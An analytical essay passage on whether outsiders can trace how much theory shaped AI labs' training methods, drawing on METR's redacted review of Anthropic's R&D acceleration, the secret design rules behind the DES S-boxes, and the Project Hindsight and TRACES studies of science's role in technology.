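METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the starting point for a question about training methods. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

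Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report showed that it differed from the public one. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote that the speedup plausibly exceeded 2, and METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a different impression than the private text would have.

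METR did not look for the influence of theory, but a team with the same access could establish a good deal about it. The team could see which loss each model used, whether anyone had compared that loss with another, and whether dated notes mention a theorem before the experiment. It would have more trouble determining what the lab would have done without the theory. METR could compare Anthropic's recent pace with its pace in earlier years, but a recipe that a lab settled on once has no earlier period to serve as a baseline.

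Publishing the answer would be harder still. Anthropic could let METR publish its conclusion, "about twice as fast", and redact the evidence because the conclusion gave rivals nothing to copy. A finding that a lab read the χPO paper, changed its loss and got a better model would itself be the kind of information that Anthropic's redactions were meant to remove, so under the same terms the public might not see even the conclusion.

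Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists their tasks as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key metrics, and does not include tracing where training methods came from.

### The secret theory behind DES

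In cryptography, designers' silence once hid a theory's influence on their work. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, in consultation with the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, including its central component, eight small tables called S-boxes that each replace six bits with four. But IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables' entries. Martin Hellman and other critics found unexplained structure in the tables and worried that it concealed a deliberate weakness.

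In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits and follows how the difference spreads through the cipher's 16 rounds. Mixing in a secret key $k$ doesn't hide the difference between two values $a$ and $b$, because the key cancels:

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

Here $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and marks where they differ. Only the S-boxes make the output difference uncertain. If one input difference leads to the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can track the difference through many rounds and recover the key.

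DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. The best repeating pattern that Biham and Shamir found has about a 1 in 234 chance of surviving two rounds. Their attack on the full cipher needs it to survive six times in a row, which happens about once in $234^6$, or $2^{47}$, attempts. The attacker therefore needs well over 100 trillion chosen messages. When they replaced the S-boxes with random ones, the cipher became much easier to break.

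Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen DES's substitution tables to resist it. One of the team's rules was that, for any given difference between two inputs to a table, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference. IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

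Coppersmith wrote 20 years after the event and had a reputation to defend. But anyone can check the published tables against the rules he described, and tables filled in at random would be very unlikely to pass. Testimony from a participant, backed by a specific trace that is unlikely to be accidental, is as strong as evidence of influence gets.

IBM kept quiet about the theory behind DES because it mattered, a reason for silence that the earlier calculation left out. A lab that hides its most useful ideas most carefully would also be silent, but so would a lab with no theory to hide. The DES S-boxes were public for about 15 years before outsiders knew enough to interpret them. Experts noticed something odd and thought it might be a trapdoor. An unexplained term in a lab's loss function could likewise come from a result that nobody outside the lab has proved yet.

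The parallel with DES is imperfect. IBM's team had itself worked out the attack, whereas the theorems about preferences are public, so a lab that uses one has less to hide. People also remember DES because the secret came out, and nobody has counted the secret designs that turned out to have no theory behind them.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American research teams traced how much science had contributed to finished technologies. Both teams could read the documents and question the people involved, but they reached very different answers.

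The US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which Sherwin and Isenson described in *Science* in 1967. Its teams identified what made each of 20 weapons systems better than its predecessor and traced the improvements back to 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that tested it. About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only about two events (0.3%) were research with no practical aim.

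The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, paid for the other study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The IIT Research Institute traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations |
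| How far back | About 20 years, mostly to 1945 | 50 years or more |
| Events | 710 | 341 |
| Basic research | 0.3% | 70% |
| Other research and development | 99.7% | 30% |

The time window explains a large part of the gap. The TRACES researchers found that basic research peaked between 20 and 30 years before an innovation, and that about 90% of it was complete ten years before. About 239 of their 341 events were basic research. Had they looked back only ten years, about 24 of those would have remained. If all 102 other events fell within those ten years, the share of basic research would have dropped from 70% to 19%. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that the work they studied rested on much older theories, such as classical and quantum mechanics, which their method did not count.

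The unit of counting explains some of the remaining gap between 19% and 0.3%. Suppose one theorem led to a device that engineers improved in 40 small steps. If a study counts each step, 1 event in 41 is scientific, or about 2%, but if it groups the steps into three stages, the share is 1 in 4. Hindsight looked for whatever made a weapon better than the one before it, so it picked up many small engineering advances. TRACES looked for key events in the history of an innovation, which favours discoveries. The choice of cases also mattered, and each sponsor had an interest in the kind of research its study found important.

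Researchers with access to a lab's files could still have the same disagreement about theory's influence. With Hindsight's method, a researcher would compare DeepSeek-V3.2 with R1 and list the corrected KL gradient, the removal of the standard deviation, the fixed routing of tokens and the thousands of new training tasks. Mathematics plausibly contributed to one or two of these changes. With the method of TRACES, the researcher would follow the limit on step size back through PPO and TRPO to the bound that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, and the same model would look like a product of theory. Neither method shows what DeepSeek would have built without a particular theorem, as the strict definition of influence requires.
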